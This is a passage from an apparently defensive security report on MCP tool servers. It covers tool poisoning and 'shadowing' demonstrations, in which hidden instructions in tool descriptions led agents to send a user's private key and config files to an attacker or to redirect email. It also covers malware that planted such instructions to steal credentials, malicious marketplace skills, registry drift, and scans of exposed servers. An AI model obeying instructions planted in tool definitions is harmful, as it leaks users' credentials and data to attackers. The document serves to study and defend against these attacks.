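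A real attacker could have stolen keys from people who used legitimate, well-written servers. Reading those servers' code or scanning their tool descriptions would not have revealed the flaw, which was in the system that built them. GitGuardian also notes that most tool servers use long-lived API keys, which a thief can keep using until someone cancels them. Running the same servers in its own account would have protected the firm from this flaw, but the firm would have had to secure its own build system.

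### Instructions hidden in a tool definition

In tool poisoning, an attacker writes instructions to the model in a tool definition, and the model carries them out using the access it already has. The attack doesn't require malware or a flaw in a build system. Invariant Labs, an AI security company, demonstrated it in *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) with a tool that added two numbers.

The tool also had a third input, called "sidenote". The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read two files on the user's computer, copy their contents into that input, and distract the user with an explanation of the arithmetic. One file held the settings for the user's other tool servers, and the other was a private login key.

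Invariant's researchers connected the tool to Cursor and asked it to add two numbers. The model read both files and passed their contents to the malicious server as a sidenote. Cursor asked for confirmation before calling the tool, but the prompt didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the key.

A second experiment was closer to the firm's situation. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted email server and to a malicious server with another addition tool. According to this tool's description, all emails had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. When the user asked the agent to email someone else, it sent the message to the address in the description instead. The agent didn't need to call the addition tool, only to have its description in the context. Invariant calls this kind of attack shadowing.

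Code review can miss these attacks because the code may do nothing wrong. The addition function only adds two numbers. The instructions are in its description, which Python programmers normally use for documentation and Python doesn't execute. A scan for code that opens private files won't find any, because the host application opens them in response to the model's output. In the second experiment, a review of the email server would also have found nothing, because that server wasn't malicious.

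With a remote server, the firm may not be able to see the code, so reviewers need to read the definitions the server returns. The software developer Simon Willison warns against giving an agent private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out, and the firm's support tickets and email together provide all three.

Invariant's experiments were laboratory demonstrations, but attackers have since used the idea in real malware. PolicyLayer's *Typosquatting MCP Servers* describes SANDWORM_MODE, which Socket disclosed on 20 February 2026. Attackers spread it through at least 19 packages with names similar to those of legitimate packages. According to SC Media, the malware created its own tool server in a hidden folder and gave it a harmless-looking name such as "dev-utils". The server contained instructions meant to make AI assistants hand over credentials without telling the user.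 The malware could reach people who had never picked a tool server from a public listing, though no count of victims has been published.

### What happened at ClawHub

ClawHub is an open marketplace of add-ons, called skills, for the AI agent OpenClaw. A skill is mainly written instructions, sometimes with code, which the agent follows using its owner's access. ClawHub isn't an MCP registry, but it shows how quickly attackers can fill an open marketplace.

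In early February 2026, Koi researcher Oren Yomtov and his own OpenClaw agent audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub. They found 341 malicious skills (12%), 335 of which appeared to come from a single campaign. The skills in that campaign typically included instructions to first install another program, which was malware. Some posed as tools for Gmail and other Google services, which a support team might well want. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, or just under 8%.

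These percentages can't be applied to tool servers. One campaign was responsible for 98% of the malicious skills in the first audit, so the 12% mostly reflects how many copies one group uploaded. Many of the skills also targeted cryptocurrency users. Koi counted listings, so its figures don't show how many people lost data.

ClawHub responded by adding two scanning systems. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the marketplace between February and May 2026 and still found five harmful skills that users could download. Palo Alto Networks sells Koi's software, so Unit 42's findings aren't fully independent of Koi's.

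One of the five skills contained 22 megabytes of padding, which made the file too big for many scanners to process. Another security company had disclosed this skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. A second skill offered financial advice and had no password-stealing code. It told the agent to recommend products from a list the publisher could change at any time, through links that earned the publisher a commission. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

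## Does an approved server stay the same?

Approval applies to a tool server as it was on the day of the review. If the firm had reviewed the fake Postmark package on 16 September 2025, it would probably have found nothing wrong, because the version that copied every email came out the next day.

An approved server can change while keeping the same registry name. Its publisher can change the registry entry, a package runner can install different dependencies, and the operator of a remote server can replace the code behind its address. This report calls such changes silent drift. Most drift is ordinary maintenance, but when a publisher uses it to make a trusted server malicious, security researchers call it a rug pull.

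*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, attributes rug pulls to the protocol's lack of a built-in way to verify that a tool definition is still the one the user accepted. According to *MCP-38*, host applications don't warn users when a definition changes.

### Changes to the registry entry

The registry records that Kraishan collected in August 2026 include each server's past versions. Of the 21,643 servers, 8,900 had more than one version. For these, Kraishan compared each version's record with the next, 37,160 pairs in all, and looked for changes in the description, packages and remote addresses.

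| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three fields | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

Kraishan classes some of these changes as silent, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. Of the 8,900 servers, 40.6% had at least one silent change. That sounds worse than it is, because about nine in ten of those servers had a rewritten description, which Kraishan always counts as a silent change, even if the publisher only corrected a typo. These descriptions are summaries of at most 100 characters, as Bharti points out in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026).

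The 370 servers that moved to a different host matter more. After the firm approves `com.example/email`, its entry might change to point to a machine that nobody at the firm has checked. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, such as a developer changing hosting companies. But the registry doesn't verify who controls a remote address, so nobody can tell a migration from a takeover by reading the entry.

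If a user's host application copied the old address into its settings, it will keep calling that address, which the publisher may have abandoned. If the application reads the registry again, it will send the firm's data to the new machine.

Publishers often correct new listings within hours. Among the servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. The data don't quite support this, because the registry doesn't record when anyone installed a server.

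Bharti followed the same registry for 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026, and found less change than Kraishan's headline figure suggests. About 75% of the entries never changed in that time. Within any 30 days, about 12% of entries changed in some way and 3% changed their description. The 5% of servers that changed most often accounted for 61% of all changes.

The two studies are compatible. Kraishan's 51.1% is a share of only the servers whose publishers had released a new version. As a share of all 21,643 servers, the figure is 21%. If the firm approved 20 servers and they behaved like Bharti's average, two or three of their entries would change in a month. New servers would change more often. In a group that Bharti followed from arrival, the rate of change in the tenth week was about a third of the rate in the first.

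Bharti recommends storing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry's text, with each approval and reviewing the entry again when the hash changes. Rechecking the servers that changed most in the past works poorly because few servers have any history of description changes. Rechecking 5% of servers this way would find only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions were about to change.

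Bharti also runs a scanner that judges registry descriptions, and 747 of its 18,543 verdicts applied to text that publishers had replaced. About half of the 747 were out of date from the start, because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. A firm that reviews servers using a marketplace's copy could make the same mistake.

Both studies cover only the official registry, which lists a small part of the servers that exist. *Ads for Agents* (2026) gathered packages with "mcp" in their names, along with server addresses from several public sources. By November 2026 it had found 332,130 servers with only a remote address and 151,497 with only a local package.

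### Changes to the tool definitions

Registry records leave out tool definitions, so neither study could measure changes to them. Suppose the publisher of an email server adds a sentence to the definition of `send_email` telling the model to include a second recipient. A client receives the new definition the next time it requests the tool list. If the publisher doesn't change the registry entry, the server still counts as unchanged in both studies.

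Researchers have to run the servers to see how definitions change. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 515 servers from npm, with 9,273 past versions in total. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. The servers also tended to gain tools, and their descriptions grew longer.

These figures compare a server's first version with its latest, so they don't give a monthly rate the firm could plan around. They also don't show the intent behind the changes, most of which are probably normal development. But over the life of a typical server, the definitions a reviewer read at the start are more likely than not to change or disappear.

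Even updates made in good faith can disrupt an agent. Liu and colleagues had a language model alter 123 servers in ways that resembled real updates, and gave agents the same tasks before and after the changes. Scores fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Today's models are stronger and may handle such changes better, but the firm would still have reason to test an update before its support staff relied on it.

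### One release, fifteen sets of dependencies

A local server can change even when its version number doesn't, because pinning the server's package may not pin its dependencies.

James Lagermann, a director at the network-security company Corelight, tracked a tool server running on an administrator's workstation in the company's lab, Zorz reported in November 2026. Nobody edited the server's configuration, which named one exact release, but over five weeks the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including a cryptography library, a library that handles login tokens and the MCP kit.

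Nothing suggests that any of those updates was malicious. But the tool servers on that workstation made more than 1,600 connections a week to 11 management systems, including the firewall. A hijacked package would have had the same access.

The AI assistants on the workstation started their servers with `uvx`. For one community server, the dependencies changed in the following way.

1. The server's developer declared which packages it needed but left their exact versions open. A declaration might say "version 2 or later", for example.
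2. The developer also kept a lock file in the project, with an exact version and hash for every package.
3. `uvx` used the open declarations and skipped the lock file.
4. It asked PyPI for versions that satisfied the declarations and installed whatever was current, which left about 60 packages free to change.
5. It stored the result and reused it for later starts. Each time it had to rebuild, it went back to PyPI.

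An assistant started one server 162 times in a week, mostly from a stored copy. Even so, the store held 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days.

Frequent rebuilding makes a laptop more likely to install a short-lived hijacked release. If an attacker hijacked a package that this server uses, and the release was available for half an hour, as in the Hades attack, a laptop that rebuilds the server every two days would have about a 1% chance of installing it. If 20 support workers' laptops each rebuilt the server at random times, the chance that at least one installed it would be nearly one in five.

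Developers can reduce the risk, but not remove it, by declaring narrower version ranges. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* warns that attackers on npm have published malware as patch releases, the smallest kind of update. A server that accepted only patch releases of a library would have installed them.

Corelight also reviewed 35 tool servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, installation or container image build. The risks differ because a fetch at every launch can change the code unnoticed, whereas someone usually decides when to build an image. Lagermann said that every administrator he had spoken to used at least one server with this problem, though they aren't a random sample.

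Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, recorded how such a change affects a tool's answers. They pinned 16 public servers to exact versions, sent test inputs to 59 of the servers' tools and repeated them over eleven weeks. During that time they had to reinstall four servers, and three tools then answered differently even though the versions were the same.

The difference came from a library that checks inputs. The servers' MCP kit accepted two major versions of it, so reinstalling could bring in a different one. The change was harmless, affecting only the wording of error messages. But a reviewer who had approved those exact server versions would have approved different code from what was now running.

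### Freezing the whole program

Corelight tested a remedy on five servers. The team pinned each one to a commit, a specific saved state of its code, and installed it once from a lock file with hashes. They then started the installed program directly instead of through the package runner, and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks they started the servers 457 times, and each server's list of installed packages still matched the list from the day of installation.

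Two weeks is a short test, but the result is easy to believe. The frozen servers no longer downloaded code when they started, so a hijacked release on PyPI couldn't reach them that way. The test helps rule out other update paths the team might have overlooked.

Freezing also blocks security fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions `uvx` would have installed that day, including some that affected security. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected server the next morning. A firm that froze its email server and never updated it would be safe from a package hijacked next month but could keep a known flaw for years.

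Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents choose deprecated servers that appeared in their training data. Some of these servers have high-severity flaws that nobody is repairing. The firm would have to replace such a server, since neither freezing nor updating it would remove the flaw.

Docker, the container company, requires a new approval for every update to a server in its catalogue. It pins each server to a specific commit, and changing that commit requires a formal proposal. AI reviewers (Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex) read the changes and write a report, and a person makes the final decision.

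### Changes on a remote machine

The firm can't keep a remote server at the version it approved, because the operator controls the code that the server runs. The firm can only check the server's address and its responses.

OX Security looked at where such addresses lead. *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an October article in The Hacker News by OX researcher Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, describes a study of 15,465 public listings. Many shared a host, which left 5,095 different hostnames. The article puts the number of registries at five, but Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, lists only three, including the official one, so it's unclear how widely OX searched.

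| What OX found | Share of hostnames | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Location outside the United States | 15.6% | 795 |
| Traffic through a consumer tunnelling service | 0.45% | 23 |
| Hostname no longer leads anywhere | 2.3% | 117 |
| Expired domain that anyone can buy | 0.1% | 6 |

A server's location matters if a firm has promised customers to keep their data in certain countries. A location outside the United States isn't a flaw in itself, and a German firm might prefer a server in Germany. OX found 19 hostnames in China and 18 in Russia. The protocol provides no way to state where a server is, and an operator can start at an American address and later send the traffic elsewhere, so a check on the day of approval may soon be out of date.

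The tunnelling services let someone offer a server from a personal computer, probably on a home network. If the firm's email tool ran on such a server, customers' messages would go to a stranger's computer.

The six expired domains are the clearest danger, though they are few. Anyone could buy one for $4 to $12 a year and put a new server at the old address. Agents that still had the address in their settings would then send the new owner their requests, along with any credentials their clients attached. An encrypted connection wouldn't protect them, because the new owner could obtain a valid certificate for the domain. The expired domains make an attack possible but aren't evidence that one has happened, and OX doesn't report how many agents still call these addresses.

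Remote servers disappear so often that a missing one is a poor warning sign. Liu and colleagues tested servers on Smithery every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They attribute most of the decline to failed deployments after updates. Padilla scanned servers on the open internet in July 2026, and within three days 193 of 464 had stopped responding as tool servers. Many of those may have been temporary, since developers can create a server for a single job.

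A server's code can change even when its web address, registry entry and repository stay the same. The OX article warns that a remote server can run code that differs completely from its public repository. The firm could read every line on GitHub and still connect to a server running a different program. The operator could also run the published code on the day of the review and replace it that night.

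A frozen local server can have a similar problem if it relies on an online service. In tests by Chen and colleagues, four tools changed their answers because of the services behind them. Three reported the weather, so their answers were expected to change. The fourth recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. Its answers grew increasingly different from the originals and by day 55 had reached the maximum difference on the researchers' scale, even though the server's recorded version hadn't changed.

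A user's permission for one request can also cover later ones. OX connected Claude Code, running the old Haiku 3.5 model, to a malicious server that first requested a harmless file. After the tester chose "always allow", the server requested a type of file that often holds passwords and received it without another prompt. According to Muncaster, Anthropic replied that the setting works as documented. A newer model might refuse the second request, but the permission would still cover it.

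### Which pin catches which change

A firm can pin a server by version number, lock file or web address, but each method fixes a different part of the server and leaves other parts free to change.

| What the firm fixes or records | Change it blocks or reveals | Change it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The server's version number | A new release, such as the Postmark imitation's version 1.0.16 | New versions of its dependencies |
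| A hash of the server's package | Different code under the same version number | Dependencies that the package runner fetches separately |
| A lock file with hashes, used at installation | A changed or hijacked dependency | Changes in online services that the server calls |
| The hash of a finished container image | Any change to the program or the packages inside it | Changes in online services that the server calls |
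| The remote server's hostname | A move to a different host | New code or a new owner at the same hostname |
| A hash of the tool definitions | A reworded description, or a new tool or input | Different behaviour under the same definition |
| Recorded answers to test inputs | Different answers to those inputs | Anything that leaves the answers unchanged |

The first four rows apply to code the firm runs. They keep the approved code in place, including any malware the reviewers missed. For a container, the firm has to pin the finished image, because if it pins only the build instructions, each new build may fetch different packages.

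On a remote server, the firm can mainly pin the hostname and the tool definitions. Kraishan suggests that clients remember the host they first connected to and alert the user if it changes. Similarly, the client can store a hash of the tool definitions at approval and block the server if the hash no longer matches. The hash check would catch a publisher who added a second recipient to the definition of `send_email`, but not one who made the same change in the server's code.

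Comparing a server's answers with recorded ones can reveal some changes in its behaviour. Chen and colleagues gave an agent 16 tasks with servers that they had secretly replaced with faulty imitations. Without checks, wrong data reached the agent in 15 tasks. With this comparison, the number fell to nine. The method suits tools that give the same answer each time. It's harder to use on a tool that sends email, because each test would send a real message unless the firm had a safe copy to test on.

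It would also have missed the Postmark imitation, whose answers looked normal. To catch that, the firm would have to look at what the server did. OWASP's *MCP04:2025*, a guide from a software-security non-profit, recommends watching for changed hashes, new dependencies and plugins that contact unknown domains. Those checks would have exposed the imitation only if the firm had also inspected its requests to Postmark. On a remote server the firm can't see such requests, and no pin would show whether the operator had started keeping copies.

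## How many tool servers are open to the internet?

Many operators of remote tool servers let anyone who finds the address call the server. In the largest published scan, Censys counted 12,520 tool servers on the public internet on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 on 6 May. Other published totals range from 492 to 200,000, mainly because the researchers counted different things.

### What a stranger can do with an open server

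Suppose the 300-person firm puts its ticket and email tools on one server with a public web address. A stranger who finds the address could try four things.

1. The stranger sends an opening handshake and gets a valid reply. This shows that a tool server is running there, but the server may still demand a login for everything else.
2. The stranger requests the tool list without a password or key, and the server returns its tool definitions. The stranger now knows that the server can search tickets and send email.
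3. The stranger calls `search_tickets`, again without a credential, and receives customers' tickets.
4. The stranger sends a specially written input that makes the server do something its developer never intended, such as running a command on the machine. For this, the server's code must have an exploitable flaw.

For most published counts, researchers listed the tools on each server but did not call them. The security company GuidePoint Security explains in *When MCP Deployment Security Makes You Say AI, AI, AI* that using the servers it found would have meant accessing data without authorisation. Goldberg adds in *Exposing the Unseen* that calling a tool can change data or run up the owner's bills.

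A server may let anyone see a tool but not run it. Some servers require a key only when a client calls a tool. GuidePoint Security also found a tool that runs shell commands but, according to its description, needs confirmation first.

A server can be dangerous even if its code has no flaws. If it lets strangers run shell commands, they can take over the machine just by using the tool as designed.

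### The scans of 2025

Goldberg's company, Knostic, looked for likely tool servers by running more than 100 filters on Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. It then wrote a script that sent each candidate a handshake and checked the reply. Knostic reported 1,862 servers. Anvilogic's *No Auth, No Control* (2025) repeated the figure on 31 August, so the scan took place by then.

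Knostic's researchers checked 119 of the servers by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without a login. Goldberg concludes that none of the servers were secure. But Knostic had searched for servers that answered a handshake without a login, so it would have missed any that required one. Its result therefore can't show what share of all tool servers are open without a login.

TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, published a much smaller number in July 2025. Its *MCP Security* reports 492 servers with neither a client login nor encrypted traffic. Together they offered 1,402 tools, and at least eight of the servers could manage cloud resources such as virtual machines.

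TrendAI's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* raises the count to 1,467, but later accounts give different dates for the count. Saleme's *May 2026* (2026) dates the update to 28 April 2026 and concludes that the number tripled in nine months. The update cites a vulnerability that INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates to 11 April in *CVE-2026-5058* (2026), so the current version of the article can't be older than that.

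The count itself is older. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, another TrendAI report, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, gives the same 1,467 and places the growth in the second half of 2025. If TrendAI used the same test both times, the number tripled in about six months. But the tests may have differed, because the first count covered only servers without encryption, while the update describes the 1,467 only as "exposed".

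Bitsight, a company that measures cyber risk, found roughly 1,000 open MCP servers, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (11 December 2025). Bitsight's João Cruz explains the method in *It's 2 AM. Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?* The researchers looked for web addresses with signs of MCP, such as "mcp" in the hostname, and tried three common paths at each. They counted only servers that returned their full tool list without a login.

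An attacker could do serious harm with some of those tools. One server could run commands inside a company's Kubernetes cluster, the system that manages its containers. Another could send WhatsApp messages in bulk. Cruz inferred these abilities from the tool definitions and didn't test them.

### The larger scans of 2026

Censys found about ten times as many servers as the 2025 scans, but most of the difference may be due to its method. It found 4,823 of its 12,520 servers only by using a hostname, and a scan that checks bare IP addresses would miss those. Censys had also collected this data for only four days when it made the first count, so the jump to 21,000 eight days later probably came from finding servers that were already there.

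Of the 12,520 servers, 11,379 listed at least one tool. Censys sorted them by tool name and found 1,056 with tools for database queries, 145 for email and other notifications, and 27 for tracking issues or support tickets. Roughly 90 had a tool with a name like `run_command` or `shell_exec`, though Censys didn't run any of these tools.

In about June 2026, GuidePoint Security did a narrower search, looking only for servers running on uvicorn, a web server for Python programs. It found 2,305 that completed a handshake and returned a list of what they offered, or 2,045 after removing one large group of copies. These included 28 healthcare servers and 59 finance and trading servers, some of which had tools for placing live orders. The healthcare and finance counts are approximate because GuidePoint used an AI model to sort the servers and only spot-checked the results.

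These scans don't give a useful estimate of the share of servers without a login, because they mostly looked for open ones. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also counted servers that require a login. The researchers collected 28,715 candidates from two search engines and confirmed 7,973 as live tool servers. They checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

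| Login method | Servers | Share of the 7,973 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.6% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.0% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.5% |

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The MCP specification recommends OAuth for remote servers but doesn't require any login.

Zhou and colleagues then looked at a random sample of the servers without a login. Most were tests or demonstrations and didn't seem to hold anything sensitive. One belonged to a company's customer-management system. Its owner had meant it for internal use but forgot to add a login, so anyone who connected could look up more than 5,000 records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

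The team tested the login systems of 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Many of the flaws could leak private information or let an attacker take over an account. In 96.6% of the tested servers, there was a flaw in dynamic client registration, which lets a new client application register itself without the operator's help.

The 119 servers aren't typical of all 2,428 that used OAuth, because the best-protected servers were the least likely to be tested. The researchers could test only servers with automatic sign-up, and strict company access controls kept them out of 316 servers.

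The table below puts the counts side by side.

| Source | Date | Number | What the researchers had established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knostic | By August 2025 | 1,862 | The servers answered a handshake; all 119 checked by hand listed their tools |
| TrendAI | July 2025 | 492 | The servers had no login and no encryption |
| TrendAI | Second half of 2025 | 1,467 | The servers were "exposed", and some listed tools for databases or medical notes |
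| Cruz | By December 2025 | About 1,000 | The servers listed all their tools without a login |
| Censys | 28 April 2026 | 12,520 | The servers answered; 11,379 listed a tool |
| Censys | 6 May 2026 | Over 21,000 | The servers answered |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | The servers answered; 3,233 had no login |
| GuidePoint Security | About June 2026 | 2,305 | The servers reported what they offered, without a login |
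| Padilla | July 2026 | 640 | The servers answered; tests of 414 led to 68 confirmed vulnerabilities |
| OX Security | April 2026 | 7,000+ | "Publicly accessible", with no method given |
| OX Security | April 2026 | Up to 200,000 | An estimate |

TrendAI's two scans are the best evidence of growth, because the same company did both. Counts from different companies vary too much for the table as a whole to show a trend. Knostic's count was nearly four times TrendAI's in the same summer, and GuidePoint found far fewer servers in June 2026 than Censys had found in April.

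Future scans will also need a different test, because most of these researchers identified servers by the opening handshake, which the July 2026 version of the protocol dropped. The same method could miss servers built only for newer versions.

### What happened when Padilla tested the servers

Padilla went further than most of the other researchers by calling tools and sending the servers hostile inputs. In July 2026 Padilla collected addresses from eleven sources and confirmed 640 servers over four runs. A testing program called Corvus audited 414 of them. The other 226 had rejected the first probes, sent replies that Corvus couldn't use, or gone offline. Padilla notes that the excluded servers may be more or less secure than the audited ones.

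Padilla reviewed the strongest results by hand and filed 68 vulnerability reports. One server copied search text straight into a database query. When Corvus added a condition that is always true, the reply became much longer, which showed that the database had run the added text. The developer has since fixed this flaw.

The evidence for another reported flaw is weaker. A document-processing server would fetch any web address it received, so Corvus gave it the internal address where machines in Amazon's cloud can collect their own access keys. The reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect. Padilla treats it as confirmation that the server could reach the keys, but a failed connection can also take several seconds to time out.

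The 68 reports can't be converted directly into a share of servers, because one server can have several flaws and several servers can run the same flawed package. Corvus's automatic tests also flagged many problems that Padilla didn't confirm, such as possible command injection on 38 servers. Padilla says such counts are estimates.

Padilla's most prominent finding is that 380 of the 414 audited servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Padilla later calls these "unauthenticated servers", but a server without OAuth may still require a fixed token or an API key. In the third run, only 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23%) would run a tool without any credential.

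Out of 100 such servers, about 92 would lack OAuth, but only about 23 would let a stranger run a tool without a credential. The other 69 or so of those 92 would require some kind of credential. These figures are rough because the two percentages come from different groups of servers. Some of the 69 may also be open in practice, since Padilla often found tokens that were empty or easy to guess.

The same confusion could arise with Zhou and colleagues' results. About 70% of their servers lacked OAuth, but only 41% had no login.

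Padilla's 23% is also the best available evidence on what share of servers that complete a handshake without a credential will then run a tool. The figure covers 464 such servers and comes from a single run by one researcher, so it would be risky to apply it to Censys's 12,520.

Padilla also reports 687 "tool instances" that let anyone run shell commands without a login. Censys had earlier published the same number, but as a count of servers whose tool names suggested control over a computer system. Padilla cites Censys for other figures but presents the 687 as a new finding. Padilla also links the number to the 640 confirmed servers in one place and, less clearly, to the 414 audited servers in another.

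The match could be a coincidence, but Padilla's other results make that unlikely. Padilla describes the servers rated critical as those with unauthenticated shell access. There were 17 in the second run, 41 in the third and 35 in the fourth. That is at most 93 different servers, which would need to average more than seven shell tools each to reach 687. The number probably came from Censys, in which case the two reports aren't independent evidence for it.

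Only nine of the 41 critical servers in the third run (22%) were gone three days later, compared with 193 of all 464 (41.6%). Padilla suggests that the most dangerous servers stay up because people use them for real work. That's plausible, but the evidence is limited to 41 servers over three days.

### Copies, decoys and servers that are open on purpose

Even an accurate count of open servers would overstate the number of careless organisations, because one operator can run many servers. Censys found 177 on a single IP address, and 5,336 of the servers it found had exactly the same tools as at least one other. Some of these would belong to separate organisations running the same product, but others clearly belonged to one project, such as 319 local versions of a "Civic Agent Network".

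GuidePoint removed 260 copies of a server called "news-extractor", nearly all on one company's network. Censys had counted 262 servers with that name, probably the same group. Zhou and colleagues removed duplicates by IP address and port, but when they later checked 1,118 of their OAuth servers by hand, they discarded another 387 as redundant. Their total of 7,973 may therefore include many repeats.

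Some apparent servers are honeypots, decoys that defenders set up to attract and study attackers. Cruz found more than 1,100 likely honeypots, more than the number of real open servers in the same scan. They were easy to spot because they all gave the same session number and none returned valid data when Bitsight tried to start a connection.

Censys found a server named "prod-corp-mcp-server" that appeared to expose production settings and API keys across 18 hosts. The keys didn't look genuine, and Censys thinks the server was most likely a honeypot or an invented test. A decoy that lists convincing tools would be harder to recognise and would pass the tests in most of these scans. TrendAI's articles don't mention honeypots, so some of its 1,467 servers may be decoys.

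Other servers are open on purpose. Cruz found several that only let AI applications read a product's public documentation, where a login would serve little purpose.

Short-lived servers, by contrast, can make the totals too low, because a scan on a single day misses servers that were open only the week before. Padilla found at most 464 servers in any one run but 640 across all runs. A developer's test server can leak real data even if it's only up for an afternoon.

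### Where the figure of 200,000 came from

The largest number comes from OX Security, which reported more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total" in April 2026. Its report doesn't explain how it arrived at either figure. According to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, an unofficial copy of a news article, OX extrapolated the larger figure from the 7,000. If so, OX assumed about 28 hidden instances for every one it could see, and it hasn't published a reason for that ratio.

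It's also unclear what the 7,000 are. The same article describes them as servers on public addresses with the stdio transport active, but a stdio server has no network address for a scan to find. OX was probably counting web applications that start their own tool servers, which would fit its list of affected products, including LiteLLM and LangFlow. If so, most of the 7,000 aren't tool servers as Censys defines them.

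OX confirmed the problem by running commands on six live platforms, far fewer than 200,000. Its report also lists ten entries for vulnerabilities in named products. Anthropic disputes that the underlying behaviour is a flaw.

OX changed "instances" to "up to 200K Servers" in the title of its own report. Computing then dropped "up to" from its headline, *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim*. A reader could easily think somebody had found and tested 200,000 servers.

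### Whose mistakes the scans count

Most of these scans started from internet addresses, so they can include servers that were never in any registry. Padilla also drew on three public catalogues but mixed them with eight other sources. The scans therefore can't show whether a server from a registry is more likely to be open than one an organisation built for itself.

Internet scans also miss the attacks that make registries dangerous. A firm could have been leaking every message it sent through the fake Postmark package without having any server visible to Censys.

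The scans mostly count poorly deployed servers. The customer-management server that Zhou and colleagues found leaked 5,000 records because its owner put it on the internet without a login, not because of a malicious author or a hijacked package. The 300-person firm could make the same mistake if it moved its tools from staff laptops to its own cloud account, even if it had written all the code itself.

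The open-server counts are therefore at least as relevant to organisations that run their own servers as to those that use public registries. They show that many operators have failed to keep their servers on a private network, or haven't tried. Because a firm can do this, the counts don't show that self-hosting is a bad idea.

Padilla puts much of the blame on the software kits, which don't require a login by default for servers on the network. Early versions of the databases Elasticsearch and Redis had the same problem. Padilla recommends that the kits turn on OAuth by default.

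Registry users also have some reason to worry about open servers. On 39 of the exposed hosts, TrendAI found a tool called Graphiti Agent Memory, which keeps what an agent learns from one conversation to the next. If a firm chose a remote memory server from a public listing and the server's operator required no login, anyone might be able to read what the firm's agents had saved there.

The scans also can't reach servers inside company networks. Cruz warns that many of these may lack a login too, so a dishonest employee or an intruder who had already broken into another machine could use them.

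Attackers can run the same searches as the researchers, so an obscure address is little protection. GuidePoint Security finished its project in under a day, with an AI model writing the scanning code. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) examined 14 days of logs from one small web host and found that somebody was systematically looking for tool servers and AI assistants' settings files, though the host had neither.

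The firm can use a computer outside its network to check whether its own servers are open. It should request each server's tool list without a credential, then try a harmless tool call, and both requests should fail.

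## How many published servers have flawed code?

Roughly 8% of the servers in the official registry whose code is public have a serious security flaw, and the true share may be higher. Kraishan scanned 14,353 of these servers in the August 2026 census and flagged 11.1% for at least one high-severity problem. Correcting for false alarms lowers that figure to about 7.6%. Other researchers' rates range from 3% to 70%, mainly because they looked for different flaws in different sets of servers.

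These studies mostly examine published code rather than running servers, so they include servers that internet scans can't reach, such as an email server that runs only on a support worker's laptop. But they don't show how many people use a flawed server or whether anyone has attacked it.

### Eight kinds of flaw

The 14,353 servers make up two-thirds of the registry. Most of the others had no usable link to their code, and 2,548 linked to repositories that no longer exist. Kraishan's scanner searched up to 40 files in each repository for 31 text patterns, grouped into eight kinds of flaw.

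Harmless code can also match a pattern, so Kraishan checked 42 findings of each kind by hand to measure how often this happened. The scanner had found no tool poisoning to check.

| Flaw | Severity | Servers flagged | Real among 42 checked | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network exposure without a login | High | 9.57% | 30 | 6.83% |
| Dependency with no fixed version | Low | 2.96% | 39 | 2.75% |
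| Fetching any web address it receives | Medium | 1.33% | 30 | 0.95% |
| Passing a caller's token to another service | High | 0.68% | 33 | 0.54% |
| Careless handling of passwords and keys | Medium | 0.69% | 16 | 0.26% |
| Broader access than the tool needs | Medium | 0.88% | 10 | 0.21% |
| Command or code injection | High | 1.06% | 7 | 0.18% |
| Tool poisoning | High | 0% | – | – |

Most of the serious findings involve network exposure, meaning code that accepts connections from other machines by default, turns off the login check, or lets any website call the server from a visitor's browser. Such code doesn't necessarily put a server on the internet, but if a support worker runs an email tool server with this code on an office laptop, other machines on the same network may be able to send email through it.

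For this flaw, the correction works as follows.

1. The scanner flagged 1,373 of the 14,353 servers, or 9.57%.
2. Of the 42 findings that Kraishan checked, 30 were real, or 71.4%.
3. Multiplying 9.57% by 71.4% gives 6.83%.

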